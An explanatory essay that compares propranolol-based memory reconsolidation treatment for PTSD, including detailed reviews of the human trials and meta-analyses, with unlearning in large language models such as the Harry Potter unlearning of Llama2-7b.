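# What targeted memory removal in humans suggests about unlearning in language models

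## What is being compared: memories in people and knowledge in language models

Targeted memory removal is the attempt to weaken or delete one memory while leaving the rest of the mind unchanged. One much-studied method in people uses propranolol, a beta blocker that stops adrenaline from acting on certain receptors and is ordinarily prescribed for high blood pressure. Researchers give it around the time a patient recalls a trauma, hoping the memory will later carry less fear. The counterpart in artificial intelligence is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. The models concerned are large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers want unlearning because these models can reproduce private data, copyrighted books and dangerous instructions. The two lines of research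 share an aim but very few methods or mechanisms, so the comparison is an analogy that can fail at any step.

### One patient and one model

In 2002 Rita Magil was driving through Montreal when a car ran a red light and pushed hers into a building. A pillar tore through the car and stopped about a foot from her face. Her broken ribs and collarbone healed, but she developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person involuntarily relives a past event. McGowan's *How Much of Your Memory Is True?* describes how the image of the pillars would come to her while she was cooking or shopping, and her heart would pound. She volunteered for an experiment by the psychologist Alain Brunet of McGill University. According to CBS News' *A Pill To Forget?* (2006), she wrote down every detail of the crash she could remember and then took propranolol. A week later, electrodes measured her body's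 stress response while she listened to a retelling. "No reaction," she said. She also reported no more nightmares, and she still knew what had happened to her.

McGowan has Magil taking the pill before the recall, not after it, and later trials used that order too. In *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, a trial published by Brunet and colleagues in 2018, 60 adults with long-standing PTSD took propranolol or a placebo 90 minutes before recalling their trauma, once a week for six weeks. For the recall, patients wrote a one-page account of the worst moments, including at least five bodily sensations, and read it aloud to the therapist, according to Psychiatric News' *Propranolol Combined With Reactivation Therapy May Reduce PTSD Symptoms*.

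We can't conclude from Magil's recovery alone that the drug worked on the recalled memory. Another participant in the early study, Louise O'Donnell-Jasmin, took propranolol while watching a pleasant film. She was a control, so the researchers did not expect her to improve, but CBS News reported that she made the most dramatic recovery of all. Roger Pitman, the Harvard psychiatrist who worked with Brunet, guessed that she had been thinking about her trauma during the film, which is possible but can't be established from one patient.

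In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter novels. The model, Meta's Llama2-7b, has about seven billion adjustable numbers. They trained it further on the text of the books, but replaced the expected continuations with ones that a model unfamiliar with the books might plausibly give. The original training took more than 184,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and the further training took about one hour. The model originally completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and afterwards with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge changed little. Six fell, by at most 2.3 percentage points, and one rose slightly.

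Eldan and Russinovich wrote that they had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) gave the altered model fewer than a dozen prompts, and it repeatedly mentioned the series and correctly explained that "muggle" is a term from the books. That is far too few prompts to estimate how much knowledge survived, but the correct answer about "muggle" shows that the erasure was incomplete.

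### Which kind of memory

Magil lost a feeling but kept the facts, while the training on Llama2-7b targeted the facts. Psychologists have had terms for this difference for decades. Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, the recollection of particular events in one's own life, from semantic memory, the general knowledge shared within a culture. *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge in ageing* gives an example of each: remembering that one read *1984* in Hyde Park yesterday is episodic, and knowing that George Orwell wrote it is semantic.

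The line between episodic and semantic memory is not sharp. Addis and Szpunar (2024), in *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, point out that Tulving offered his distinction as a first step in sorting observations, and that memories of events are full of general knowledge. A person who remembers a birthday party relies on knowing what birthday parties are. Tibon and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of retrieval by scanning people's brains during closely matched tasks. According to Nautilus' *New Study Throws a Wrench in Our Understanding of Memory*, 40 people recalled pairings of logos and brand names, some familiar from everyday life and others learned earlier in the study, and the researchers found no real difference in brain activity. A scanner that measures blood flow could miss a difference at a finer scale, so the result does not prove that there is only one memory system.

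Emotional memory is the learned reaction that a reminder sets off, such as a pounding heart, sweating or an urge to get away. A person can have this reaction without knowing the facts behind it, or know the facts without having the reaction. In fear conditioning, a standard laboratory procedure, researchers present a harmless cue together with something unpleasant, such as a mild shock, until the cue alone provokes a reaction. *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation* cites such an experiment on patients with brain damage. Patients who had lost the amygdala, a region central to fear, on both sides of the brain could report which cue went with the unpleasant event, but showed no sweat response to that cue. Patients with damage to both hippocampi, which support memory for facts and events, showed the sweat response but could not report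 which cue went with the unpleasant event.

Propranolol seems to act mainly on the emotional part of a memory. Kindt and van Emmerik, in *New avenues for treating emotional memory disorders* (2016), report that in their own laboratory's experiments the drug removed the fear from a recalled memory without changing the recollection of the threatening event. But it may affect only part of the emotional response. Schwabe, Nader and Pruessner, in *Reconsolidation of Human Memory* (2014), note that the drug reduced the startle response, the reflexive flinch at a sudden noise, but apparently not the sweat response.

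A language model has nothing that plainly matches the emotional part of a memory. It has no heart rate for a treatment to lower, and it did not experience reading a novel as an event in its life. Its knowledge is closest to semantic memory, which *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes, after Tulving, as a mental thesaurus for language and factual knowledge. The best-known human intervention therefore leaves intact the kind of memory that unlearning usually targets. Unlearning would be closer to Magil's treatment if the model could still recount the plot of the novels but no longer tended to bring up wizards whenever a prompt mentioned a scar.

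### Storage and expression

A person with a name on the tip of the tongue has stored the name but cannot produce it. Failure to produce information is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, both in people and in language models.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the gap between storing and recalling facts in language models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and checked whether it could complete the text or answer a question added at the end. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions in different wordings and in both directions, for instance which venue hosted Oasis's first concert, and which band first played at that venue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 25 to 33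 percent when they answered without extra reasoning. When models could reason first, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. The storage test also relies on behaviour, so it can miss a stored fact that no passage prompts the model to produce. Even so, a model's wrong answer to a plain question is weak evidence of what its weights still hold.

For unlearning, this is the difference between suppression, which stops knowledge from being expressed, and removal, which takes it out of storage. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a model that refuses to answer has not necessarily lost the information.

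The same doubt applies to propranolol. In animals, researchers have caused amnesia by giving other, stronger drugs after recall, then restored the memory with another dose of the same drug before the test. A second dose should not restore a memory that had been destroyed. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, therefore ask whether such drugs sometimes leave the memory in place and tie its expression to the drugged state.

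### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The model converts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as numbers. It combines these numbers with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Given the words "Harry Potter studies", the original Llama2-7b assigned a probability of about 0.22 to "magic".

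Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The developers show the model a stretch of real text and score its prediction with a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability:

loss = −log(probability of the true next token)

If the true word is "magic", a probability of 0.22 gives a loss of about 1.5, and a probability of 0.9 would give about 0.1. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This quantity is the gradient. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

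new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. The sentence "Ron is Harry's friend" changes a great many weights a little, and millions of other sentences change the same weights, so the fact isn't stored in one particular place. Some weights matter more than others to a given fact, and researchers can sometimes find them, but the model also uses those weights for other things.

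Eldan and Russinovich show why that makes removal awkward. The simplest method is to run training in reverse on the unwanted text, penalising the model for each correct prediction. But most of the words in a novel are predictable from English alone. If Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" does little to remove what it knows about wizards and instead damages its grasp of the phrase "my name is".

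### Dispositions and personas

Weights also hold dispositions, such as honesty, caution or fearfulness. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. If a model says it does not know the opening hours of a tiny village museum, and is just as frank about an obscure poem or an unfamiliar medicine, it has a disposition to admit ignorance.

A persona is the set of dispositions and self-descriptions that a model presents as one character. For example, the assistant on a shop's website may introduce itself by name, stay patient with an angry customer and say it is an AI when asked. Customers see these traits together and recognise the same character on their next visit. Written instructions can supply part of a persona, such as the name, and training supplies much of the rest.

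Developers usually instil dispositions after the main training, by training the model further on examples of the answers they prefer. This also uses gradient descent and changes the same weights that hold the facts, so an update meant to change facts can disturb dispositions, and vice versa. When Eldan and Russinovich asked their altered model who Harry Potter was, it answered that he was "a British actor, writer, and director". One invented answer does not establish a new disposition, but it shows that removing a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "I don't know".

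### Four questions, and two unlike systems

The same four questions apply to the patient and to the model:

- What does the intervention act on? It might be a stored memory, a feeling attached to it, or only the route by which it comes out.
- What else does it damage? Loss of knowledge or ability that the intervention should have left alone is collateral damage.
- Does the target return, with time, with a reminder or with a little new training?
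- Does character change? O'Donnell-Jasmin told CBS News, "I have regained my identity." *Memory-Modulation* raises a less comfortable possibility, that a memory without its pain has less power to guide a person's preferences and choices.

The answers for brains and models may differ because the two change in different ways. A brain is always learning, and recalling a memory can change it. Schwabe and colleagues review evidence that a recalled memory can become unstable and need to be stored again. The propranolol treatment relies on this proposed process, called reconsolidation. A language model uses its weights to answer a question but doesn't change them, however many questions about Hogwarts it answers. The weights change only when someone trains the model. Unlearning does involve running the model on the unwanted text, which is a little like reminding a patient of a trauma, but the change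 comes from the training update that follows.

Many products also give a model notes from past conversations or documents to search. These are stored outside the weights and can change from day to day. Xu and colleagues point out that a system may use these sources to return information that its developers have just trained out of the model.

The targets also differ in origin. Magil's memory came from one morning at a crossroads, whereas a model's knowledge of Harry Potter may come from reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan fiction as well as the novels. Developers often cannot list every text that contributed. Training against the books alone may leave intact what the model learned from the other sources.

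The last difference is that controlled comparisons are easier with models. Researchers can copy a model, alter the copy and put the same questions to both, as Eldan and Russinovich did. In principle they can also train a new model on everything except the unwanted text, to see how a model that never learned it behaves, though at the scale of Llama2-7b that means repeating those 184,000 hours. Doctors can compare Magil with her own past, but not with a Magil who lived through the same weeks without the drug, so they have to compare groups of patients. In Brunet's trial of 60 adults, the patients on placebo improved by about 1.25 standard deviations on the clinicians' scale, against 1.76 for those on propranolol. Most of the improvement that a treated patient noticed might well have come without the drug.

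## How recalled memories become changeable and what propranolol does

Brunet timed the drug to the moment of recall because of a theory that recalling a memory makes it fragile again. Researchers had long believed that a memory is fragile only just after learning, while it goes through a process called consolidation. Over a few hours, the connections between the brain cells involved change in strength, and the cells make new proteins that fix those changes in place. A drug that stops cells from making protein can prevent consolidation, but it generally has no effect on a memory that has already consolidated. Reconsolidation would be a second round of the same process, set off by recall.

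### From electroshock to protein synthesis

The idea grew out of experiments with electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain strong enough to cause a seizure. *Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020) describes how Misanin, Miller and Lewis used it in 1968 on animals that had learned to fear a cue. A shock soon after training, while the memory was still consolidating, caused amnesia. After consolidation, a shock caused amnesia only if the researchers first presented the cue again, and the amnesia was then just as strong. Researchers call this step reactivation, which means deliberately bringing a memory to mind, or presenting its cue, before an intervention.

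Two studies published in 1976 tried the method on people, with opposite results. Rubin asked 28 patients with obsessions, compulsions, delusions or hallucinations to bring on their symptoms, then gave them electroconvulsive treatment while they were awake. Some reported relief for as long as ten years. Squire, Slater and Chace reminded depressed patients of previously learned material just before electroconvulsive treatment and found no amnesia for it. They suspected that the method had worked in animals because cues for shock or food were arousing, unlike the patients' neutral memories. According to *Does reconsolidation occur in humans?* (2011), other animal experiments refuted that explanation, but interest had faded by then and did not recover until the late 1990s.

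In 2000 Nader, Schafe and LeDoux revived the field with a much more precise tool. They trained rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, later played the tone once, and then infused anisomycin, which stops cells from making protein, directly into the amygdala. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (Kindt, 2018) reports that the rats' fear was intact four hours later but much weaker after 24 hours. The result was the same whether the reminder came one day or 14 days after training, so the drug was not just interrupting a slow first consolidation.

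On the reconsolidation account, the tone that frightened the rats also acted as a reminder that made their fear memory unstable. That memory was stored as an engram, a physical trace in a set of brain cells and their connections. *Does reconsolidation occur in humans?* estimates that the unstable period starts 3 to 10 minutes after the reminder, lasts at least an hour, and ends within six hours. For the memory to persist, the cells have to restabilise it by switching on genes and making proteins again. If a drug prevents that, the memory should weaken or disappear. This puts the memory at risk, but Kindt notes that it may also benefit an animal by letting it update an old memory.

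Kindt and Soeter (2018), in *Pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear is time and sleep dependent*, draw on research on consolidation to suggest why the rats were still afraid at four hours, even though the memory was already unstable. They propose that a surprising reminder leaves a temporary chemical tag on the connections involved, and that the tag captures new proteins as the cell makes them. The old connections keep working in the meantime, but they fade if no proteins arrive before the tag decays, which takes less than three hours. This remains a hypothesis in humans because nobody can watch the process in a living person's brain.

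### How propranolol acts

Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people. Propranolol is safer, but it interferes with restabilisation only indirectly. During stress, adrenaline and the closely related noradrenaline bind to beta-adrenergic receptors on the surface of cells. The receptors then raise the level of cyclic AMP inside the cell, a messenger molecule that activates the enzyme protein kinase A. This enzyme activates CREB, a protein that switches on genes for proteins that restabilisation needs. Propranolol occupies the receptors without activating them, so this sequence does not start.

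The amygdala relies on these receptors when it processes emotional events. *Beyond extinction* (Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet, 2009) therefore suggests that the drug disrupts the fear memory in the amygdala but not the factual memory in the hippocampus.

Experiments on rats had already complicated this account. *Attenuation of Emotional and Nonemotional Memories after their Reactivation* (Przybyslawski, Roullet and Sara, 1999) tested rats in a maze with eight arms, three of which always held chocolate-flavoured cereal. The researchers rotated the maze between runs, so the rats had to navigate by the objects around it. Once a rat knew the task well, it made a single reminder run the next day and then received an injection of propranolol or salt water. Rats given propranolol five minutes after the reminder made more errors the following day than rats given salt water. An injection five hours after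 the reminder had no such effect, and the result at two hours fell in between. The evidence for a time limit was only suggestive, because the test of whether timing mattered narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The rats in this maze were mildly hungry but had nothing to fear, and they forgot where to find food, which is closer to forgetting a fact than to losing a fear. Propranolol can evidently affect more than emotional memory, at least in rats at a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The human experiments used a single 40-milligram pill, or about 0.6 milligrams per kilogram for a 70-kilogram person. Doses don't translate simply between species, but this difference in dose may be part of the reason people keep their factual memories.

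Przybyslawski and colleagues also tested fear. They gave rats one shock in a dark box and selected 21 that stayed out of it throughout a five-minute test two days later. That test served as the reminder, and the researchers then injected 11 of the rats with propranolol and 10 with salt water. After another two days, the rats given propranolol stepped into the box sooner than the others. When the drug followed the original training instead, its effect was small. The researchers had not expected a recalled memory to be more vulnerable than a new one. The memory loss in these experiments was not complete, since the rats could relearn quickly.

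### Three controls

Fear might fall after propranolol for reasons that have nothing to do with reconsolidation. The drug might still be in the body at the time of the test, or it might impair memory in general. Elsey sets out comparisons that help to separate these possibilities, and three of them matter most:

- Some subjects receive the drug without reactivation. Their memory should survive, because a stable memory has no need of new protein.
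- Others have the reminder but receive the drug outside the window, for instance six hours later. Their memory should survive too, because it has already restabilised.
- Researchers test some subjects shortly after treatment. The memory should still be intact, because the drug prevents it from stabilising and does not stop it from being expressed.

The anisomycin experiment in rats met all three conditions. Elsey adds that the treatment should affect only the recalled memory. A result that meets all these criteria is consistent with reconsolidation theory but does not prove that reconsolidation occurred, because some other process might produce the same pattern of behaviour.

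### The disappearance of the startle response

Kindt and colleagues tried the method on 60 healthy volunteers in three groups of 20. On the first day, the volunteers saw two pictures of spiders, eight times each, and one came with an electric shock to the wrist. A burst of loud noise during each picture made them blink, and electrodes near the eye recorded how hard they blinked. People blink harder when they are frightened, so the difference in blink strength between the two pictures measured the learned fear. The volunteers also rated how much they expected a shock.

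On the second day, one group took 40 milligrams of propranolol and another took a placebo. Ninety minutes later, both groups saw the shock picture once, without a shock. The third group took propranolol and saw no picture. On the third day, everyone saw both pictures ten times without shocks. This procedure produces extinction, which is new learning that a cue is now safe. Extinction competes with the old fear memory without erasing it, so the fear often reappears with time, in a new setting or after a reminder, which researchers call return of fear. To provoke it, Kindt and colleagues delivered three unannounced shocks and showed the pictures again.

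At the start of the third day, the placebo group still startled much more at the shock picture than at the safe one (t = 5.26, p < 0.001). The group that had taken propranolol before the reminder no longer showed a detectable difference. The unannounced shocks revived the fear in the placebo group but not in this group. Volunteers who had taken propranolol without a reminder kept their fear, and it also returned after extinction. The drug had no measurable effect on the ratings, so people who no longer startled more at the shock picture still knew that it predicted a shock.

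With 20 people in each group, a small remaining fear response could go unnoticed. Kindt and colleagues also left open whether the fear memory was gone or only impossible to retrieve.

A more specific objection, made in *Does reconsolidation occur in humans?*, is that the volunteers took the pill before the reminder, so the drug may have altered retrieval and not the restabilisation that follows. But people on propranolol startled as strongly during the reminder as people on placebo, which counts against this. In some later experiments, the same laboratory gave the pill five minutes after the reminder. Soeter and Kindt (2013), in *High Trait Anxiety*, pooled six of the laboratory's studies, covering 107 people on propranolol, and found a similar loss of startle across them, whether the pill was given before or after the reminder.

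The 2009 experiment included only the first of the three controls, the drug without reactivation. Kindt and Soeter added the other two nine years later. They first checked that propranolol works by acting in the brain and not merely by calming the heart. Fifteen people took propranolol and fifteen took nadolol, a beta blocker that enters the brain much less easily. The two drugs affected heart rate and blood pressure similarly. A week later, the learned startle had disappeared in the propranolol group and had grown in the nadolol group.

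To find the window, Kindt and Soeter taught 20 people to fear two pictures, one of a spider and one of a gun, then used only one as a reminder. Propranolol removed the startle response to that picture when people took it one hour after the reminder, but not when they took it two hours after. All 20 still startled at the other picture, so the drug had affected only the recalled memory. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports a broader effect when the reminder was the shock itself. Propranolol then weakened the fear of every cue that people had learned to associate with the shock.

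For the last control, another 20 people took propranolol straight after the reminder and returned 12 hours later. Those who had stayed awake all day were as afraid as before, whereas those who had slept overnight had lost the startle response. The people who had stayed awake also lost it after the following night. Fear can therefore persist for at least 12 hours after the treatment, which fits the theory. Sleep may be needed to complete the process, although Kindt and Soeter did not record how anyone slept. Groups of about ten people are small for a claim this important, and attempts to repeat the basic effect have sometimes failed.

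### Why the reminder has to be surprising

Recalling a memory does not always make it unstable. The reminder also seems to need a prediction error, which is a mismatch between what happens and what the person has learned to expect:

prediction error = what happened − what the person expected

If a shock counts as 1 and no shock as 0, someone who is certain of a shock and doesn't get one has a prediction error of −1. Someone who correctly expects no shock has an error of 0, and on this account the memory stays stable despite being recalled.

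*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Sevenster and colleagues that separated the effect of recall from that of surprise. During training, a shock followed every second appearance of the cue, so participants learned not to expect one the first time. The next day, one group saw the cue once without a shock. The cue frightened them, but nothing surprised them, and propranolol had no effect on their fear at the later test. A second group saw the cue twice and was surprised when no shock followed the second time. After propranolol, their fear dropped sharply by the following day. A third group saw the cue four times without a shock, which surprised them several times, and propranolol again had no effect.

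The four reminders had not extinguished the fear in that group either. Researchers call this condition the limbo state, in which a memory is neither reconsolidating nor giving way to new learning. The target is therefore very narrow, because showing just two extra pictures made a successful treatment useless. Stemerding and colleagues repeated the experiment with 91 people and found no benefit even from two reminders.

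The right number of reminders also depends on the original training. *Over the Edge* cites an experiment in which researchers trained crabs briefly or at length, then presented the cue alone a small, medium or large number of times. After brief training, only the small number triggered reconsolidation, and the medium number led to limbo. After longer training, both the small and medium numbers triggered reconsolidation. Kindt reports that older and stronger memories are generally harder to disrupt, although longer reminders or an unfamiliar element can sometimes make them unstable. Personality may also matter. Soeter and Kindt found that people who were more anxious in general lost less of their fear, which is discouraging because the treatment is meant for anxious people.

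Some researchers conclude that any memory can become unstable with the right reminder. That makes the theory hard to test, because whenever the drug fails they can say that the reminder was wrong. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, which reports one such failure, suggests that participants had been too unsure of the shock to be surprised by its absence, and acknowledges that this explanation is post hoc. *Prediction error governs pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear* (2013) offers a way to tell whether a memory has become unstable without waiting to see whether the fear disappears. As Kindt explains it, the measure is whether people's expectation of a shock changes after the reminder. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter has controlled everything the participant learned about the cue. It is much harder with a patient like Magil, who wrote an account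 of a crash she had already relived many times, because it isn't clear what would have surprised her.

Prediction error also drives the training of language models, but recall does not make a model's stored knowledge temporarily unstable. Recall leaves the weights unchanged, however surprising the prompt, and a training update lasts without a later step. Developers therefore cannot remove knowledge by prompting the model to recall it and then blocking its return to storage.

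### Losing the response and keeping the fact

Most psychological treatments for fear try to change what a patient believes, for example by showing that a racing heart does not lead to collapse. Propranolol seems to work without changing beliefs. In fact, Kindt reports that the treatment stops working if people's expectation of a shock falls too far during the reminder, because new learning has begun.

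Some of the emotion remains when the startle response disappears. The sweat response survives the drug, and conscious anxiety often seems to as well. In the studies that Soeter and Kindt pooled, people reported feeling less anxious in only one experiment. The best-supported result in humans is the change in the startle response, which is measured as a blink. Another reason for caution is that the drug does not always spare factual knowledge, as with the rats that forgot where the food was.

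Still, the human experiments left intact the kind of knowledge that unlearning tries to remove. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model to lose the ability to name Harry Potter's friends, and they tested it by asking questions. The volunteers in the 2009 experiment were asked, in effect, which spider came with the shock, and those on propranolol knew as well as the others, so a test like Eldan and Russinovich's would show that the drug had removed nothing.

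## What the trials of propranolol in people have found

The volunteers in the startle experiments had feared a picture for a day, and the experiments measured how strongly they blinked. Patients with PTSD have often lived with a memory for years, and they want relief from symptoms such as nightmares and dread. A trial in patients therefore has to show that recalling the memory with propranolol relieves symptoms better than recalling it with a placebo. Two trials of similar size tested this with nearly the same procedure, and only one found an advantage for the drug.

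### From 19 patients to two larger trials

The first randomised trial, which Brunet and colleagues published in 2008, had only 19 patients. According to *Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD*, they recalled their trauma in a single session, and straight afterwards nine took propranolol and ten took a placebo. A week later, the propranolol group's heart rate and sweating rose less when they heard a description of the event, but a smaller bodily reaction isn't the same as relief from PTSD. When Wood and colleagues later treated veterans with combat-related PTSD, propranolol made no significant difference to symptoms, with or without recall, as Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues (2021) note in *Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD*.

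Brunet's group then ran three open-label trials with six sessions each. Everyone in an open-label trial knows who is getting the drug, so hope can inflate the results. *Propranolol, post-traumatic stress disorder, and intensive care* reports that 86 percent of treated survivors of a 2001 industrial disaster in Toulouse lost their diagnosis, against 8 percent of a control group. The treated patients also had six weeks of recall and professional attention, so the difference can't be attributed to propranolol alone.

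The Canadian trial of 2018 dealt with this problem by giving all the patients the recall sessions but only half of them the drug. *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* reports that clinicians scored the propranolol group 11.5 points better than the placebo group after treatment. On the patients' own symptom checklist, which runs from 17 to 85, the advantage was 14.6 points. However, NEJM Journal Watch notes that only 30 of the original 60 patients, 15 in each group, completed the full protocol. An analysis that includes everyone must therefore estimate many of the final scores.

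Roullet and colleagues repeated the trial with 66 patients at three French hospitals. They used the same doses and the same written account of the trauma, and only eight patients dropped out. Scores on the checklist fell by 17.1 points with propranolol and by 18.9 with placebo. One week after treatment, 61 percent of the propranolol group and 66 percent of the placebo group no longer had PTSD. Symptoms of depression also improved about equally. Their abstract lists decreases in PTSD symptoms of 39.28 percent with propranolol and 34.48 percent with placebo, but those figures match the shares of patients who still had the diagnosis, so they do not appear to show an advantage for propranolol.

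The table compares the two trials. Each effect size is the average improvement on the patients' checklist in standard deviations, so it also depends on how widely the scores varied. The session lengths come from *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD*.

| | Canadian trial (2018) | French trial (2021) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at the start | 60 | 66 |
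| Patients who finished treatment | 30 | 58 |
| Length of each later recall session | 10–20 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Effect size with propranolol | 2.74 | 1.25 |
| Effect size with placebo | 0.55 | 1.41 |

Roullet and colleagues attribute the different outcome mainly to their placebo group, which did much better than the Canadian one. But the Canadian clinicians also saw a large improvement in their placebo patients, who didn't report much of it themselves. One possible reason is that patients on propranolol noticed a slower pulse, guessed that they had the real drug and rated themselves more hopefully, while patients on placebo guessed the opposite.

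### Why recall blurs the comparison

The placebo patients also went back over their trauma every week, with sympathetic staff present. This resembles exposure therapy, an established treatment in which patients face a frightening memory repeatedly until it distresses them less. Roullet and colleagues add that filling in the symptom checklist seven times could also have served as exposure.

In principle a placebo group solves the problem, because the shared ingredients cancel out:

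improvement with propranolol = recall + attention + passing time + drug

improvement with placebo = recall + attention + passing time

Comparing recall on propranolol with recall on placebo isolates the drug's effect only if the drug doesn't change what recall does. Propranolol may well change it. *Therapeutic potential of propranolol in central nervous system disorders* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which propranolol taken before recall weakened the retrieval of a fear memory and may have hindered extinction. If the same happens in patients, the drug could weaken the old memory while reducing the benefit of exposure, and the trial would measure only the net result. If patients improve a lot from recall alone, there is also less room for any drug to add to the improvement.

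We can't be sure that recall helped the French placebo patients, because every patient in the trial did it. Their traumas had happened more than six years earlier on average, so spontaneous recovery within six weeks seems unlikely. But people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. Roullet and colleagues doubt that sessions of three to ten minutes could produce extinction, and they attribute some of the improvement to the safe setting and the staff's kindness. The Canadian placebo patients had longer sessions but reported less improvement, the opposite of what we would expect if improvement depended mainly on the length of exposure. A trial with two more groups that did no recall, one taking propranolol and one taking placebo, would help to separate these explanations.

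In an exploratory analysis of 33 patients in the French trial who began with severe symptoms, scores kept falling for three months after propranolol and rose slightly after placebo (p = 0.048 for the difference in change). This was one hint in favour of the drug, but the two groups' scores at three months did not differ significantly.

The same French researchers later asked 46 patients 19 questions about their memory of the trauma, before and after six weeks of recall (Taïb, Birmes and colleagues, 2025, *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations*). The answers did not differ between the propranolol and placebo groups. In both groups, the patients whose symptoms improved more also found the memory less intense and felt less as if they were back in the event. Recall without a drug may therefore be able to produce what Magil experienced, which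 was keeping the facts and losing the feeling.

The largest recent trial had no placebo. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, Brunet, Durand-Zaleski, Maatoug and their co-workers trained 160 therapists in two days and let 332 adults choose their treatment (*Feasibility, Effectiveness, and Cost-utility of Implementing a Reconsolidation-Based Trauma Treatment*, 2025). Of these, 262 chose recall with propranolol and 70 chose the usual treatment. The propranolol group was about five points ahead at week seven. After a year, symptom scores had fallen by 38 points in that group and 35 in the other, and chance could easily explain the difference. People who choose a new treatment may also differ from people who decline it. The programme was cheap and quick, and sick leave cost about €4,100 per patient a year, compared with €7,400 under usual care. If recall produces most of the benefit, hospitals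 might get much of that saving without propranolol.

More placebo comparisons in patients would help, but few are close to finishing. ctis.eu's *Women victims of violences* lists a French trial that is authorised but has not begun recruiting its planned 76 participants. A trial in children is due to finish in September 2027, according to DataLookout's *Treatment of Pediatric Post-traumatic Stress Disorder With Memory Reactivation*.

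### Pooling the trials

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment of PTSD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven studies with 251 participants to get a more precise estimate than any one study could provide. The pooled relative risk was 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.93. Taken at face value, people given propranolol were about a third less likely to have a bad outcome, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 55 percent.

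The average across the seven studies combines two uses of propranolol, so it doesn't show whether the drug works on recalled memories. Four studies gave it in the hours or days after an injury or assault, to stop PTSD from developing. Only three treated people with an established memory. The drug could work for one use and not the other.

The comparison groups also differ. Most people in them took a placebo, but the group in one prevention study took nothing, and the group in a trial in Nepal took paroxetine, an antidepressant prescribed for PTSD. Both the propranolol and paroxetine groups in that trial improved. Matching an active drug would be a good result for propranolol, but equal improvement counts as no effect in a pooled ratio. Li and colleagues found almost no statistical variation between the seven results, but the test for variation is weak with studies this small, and it can't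 show that the studies tested the same thing.

Their paper also contains errors that make the estimate hard to check. They write that 307 articles met the inclusion criteria, but they include seven. Their table of the seven studies has six rows, totaling 223 people, and omits a prevention trial by Stein and colleagues. They give the dose in the Canadian and French trials as 1.67 milligrams, but patients took 1.67 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or about 117 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. They call the effect "moderate" by Cohen's criteria, a scale for differences between averages that doesn't apply to a relative risk.

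More seriously, their account of the French trial does not match the original. The propranolol group's average score at three months was 45, but Li and colleagues describe scores as remaining above 65 and read this as a lasting benefit. Roullet and colleagues used 65 as the cutoff for severe symptoms before treatment, so a score above it at three months would have meant that symptoms were still severe. Li and colleagues also attribute the large improvement on placebo to the Canadian trial, when it happened in the French one.

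The result also depends on when PTSD was measured. One week after treatment in the French trial, 39 percent of the propranolol group and 34 percent of the placebo group still had PTSD, a relative risk of 1.14, which slightly favours placebo. At three months the figures were 14 and 24 percent, a relative risk of 0.60. Roullet and colleagues warn that the later rates are biased because some patients had left the study for other treatment. Li and colleagues list 50 patients for this trial, close to the 51 who attended at three months, which suggests they used the later result.

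Other teams have pooled overlapping sets of trials and reached different conclusions. Zhao and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Raut and colleagues, also of seven studies, found no significant benefit for PTSD symptoms, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't support routine use. Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022) also found no effect, in *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo*. By contrast, Astill Wright, Horstmann and colleagues (2021), in *Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing*, analysed prevention and treatment separately and found a large effect of reconsolidation therapies in treatment, though most of their 25 trials had a significant risk of bias. In an earlier analysis, *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological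 reconsolidation-interfering strategies*, 15 of 18 effects were in the predicted direction, but one study strongly influenced the result for each type of disorder.

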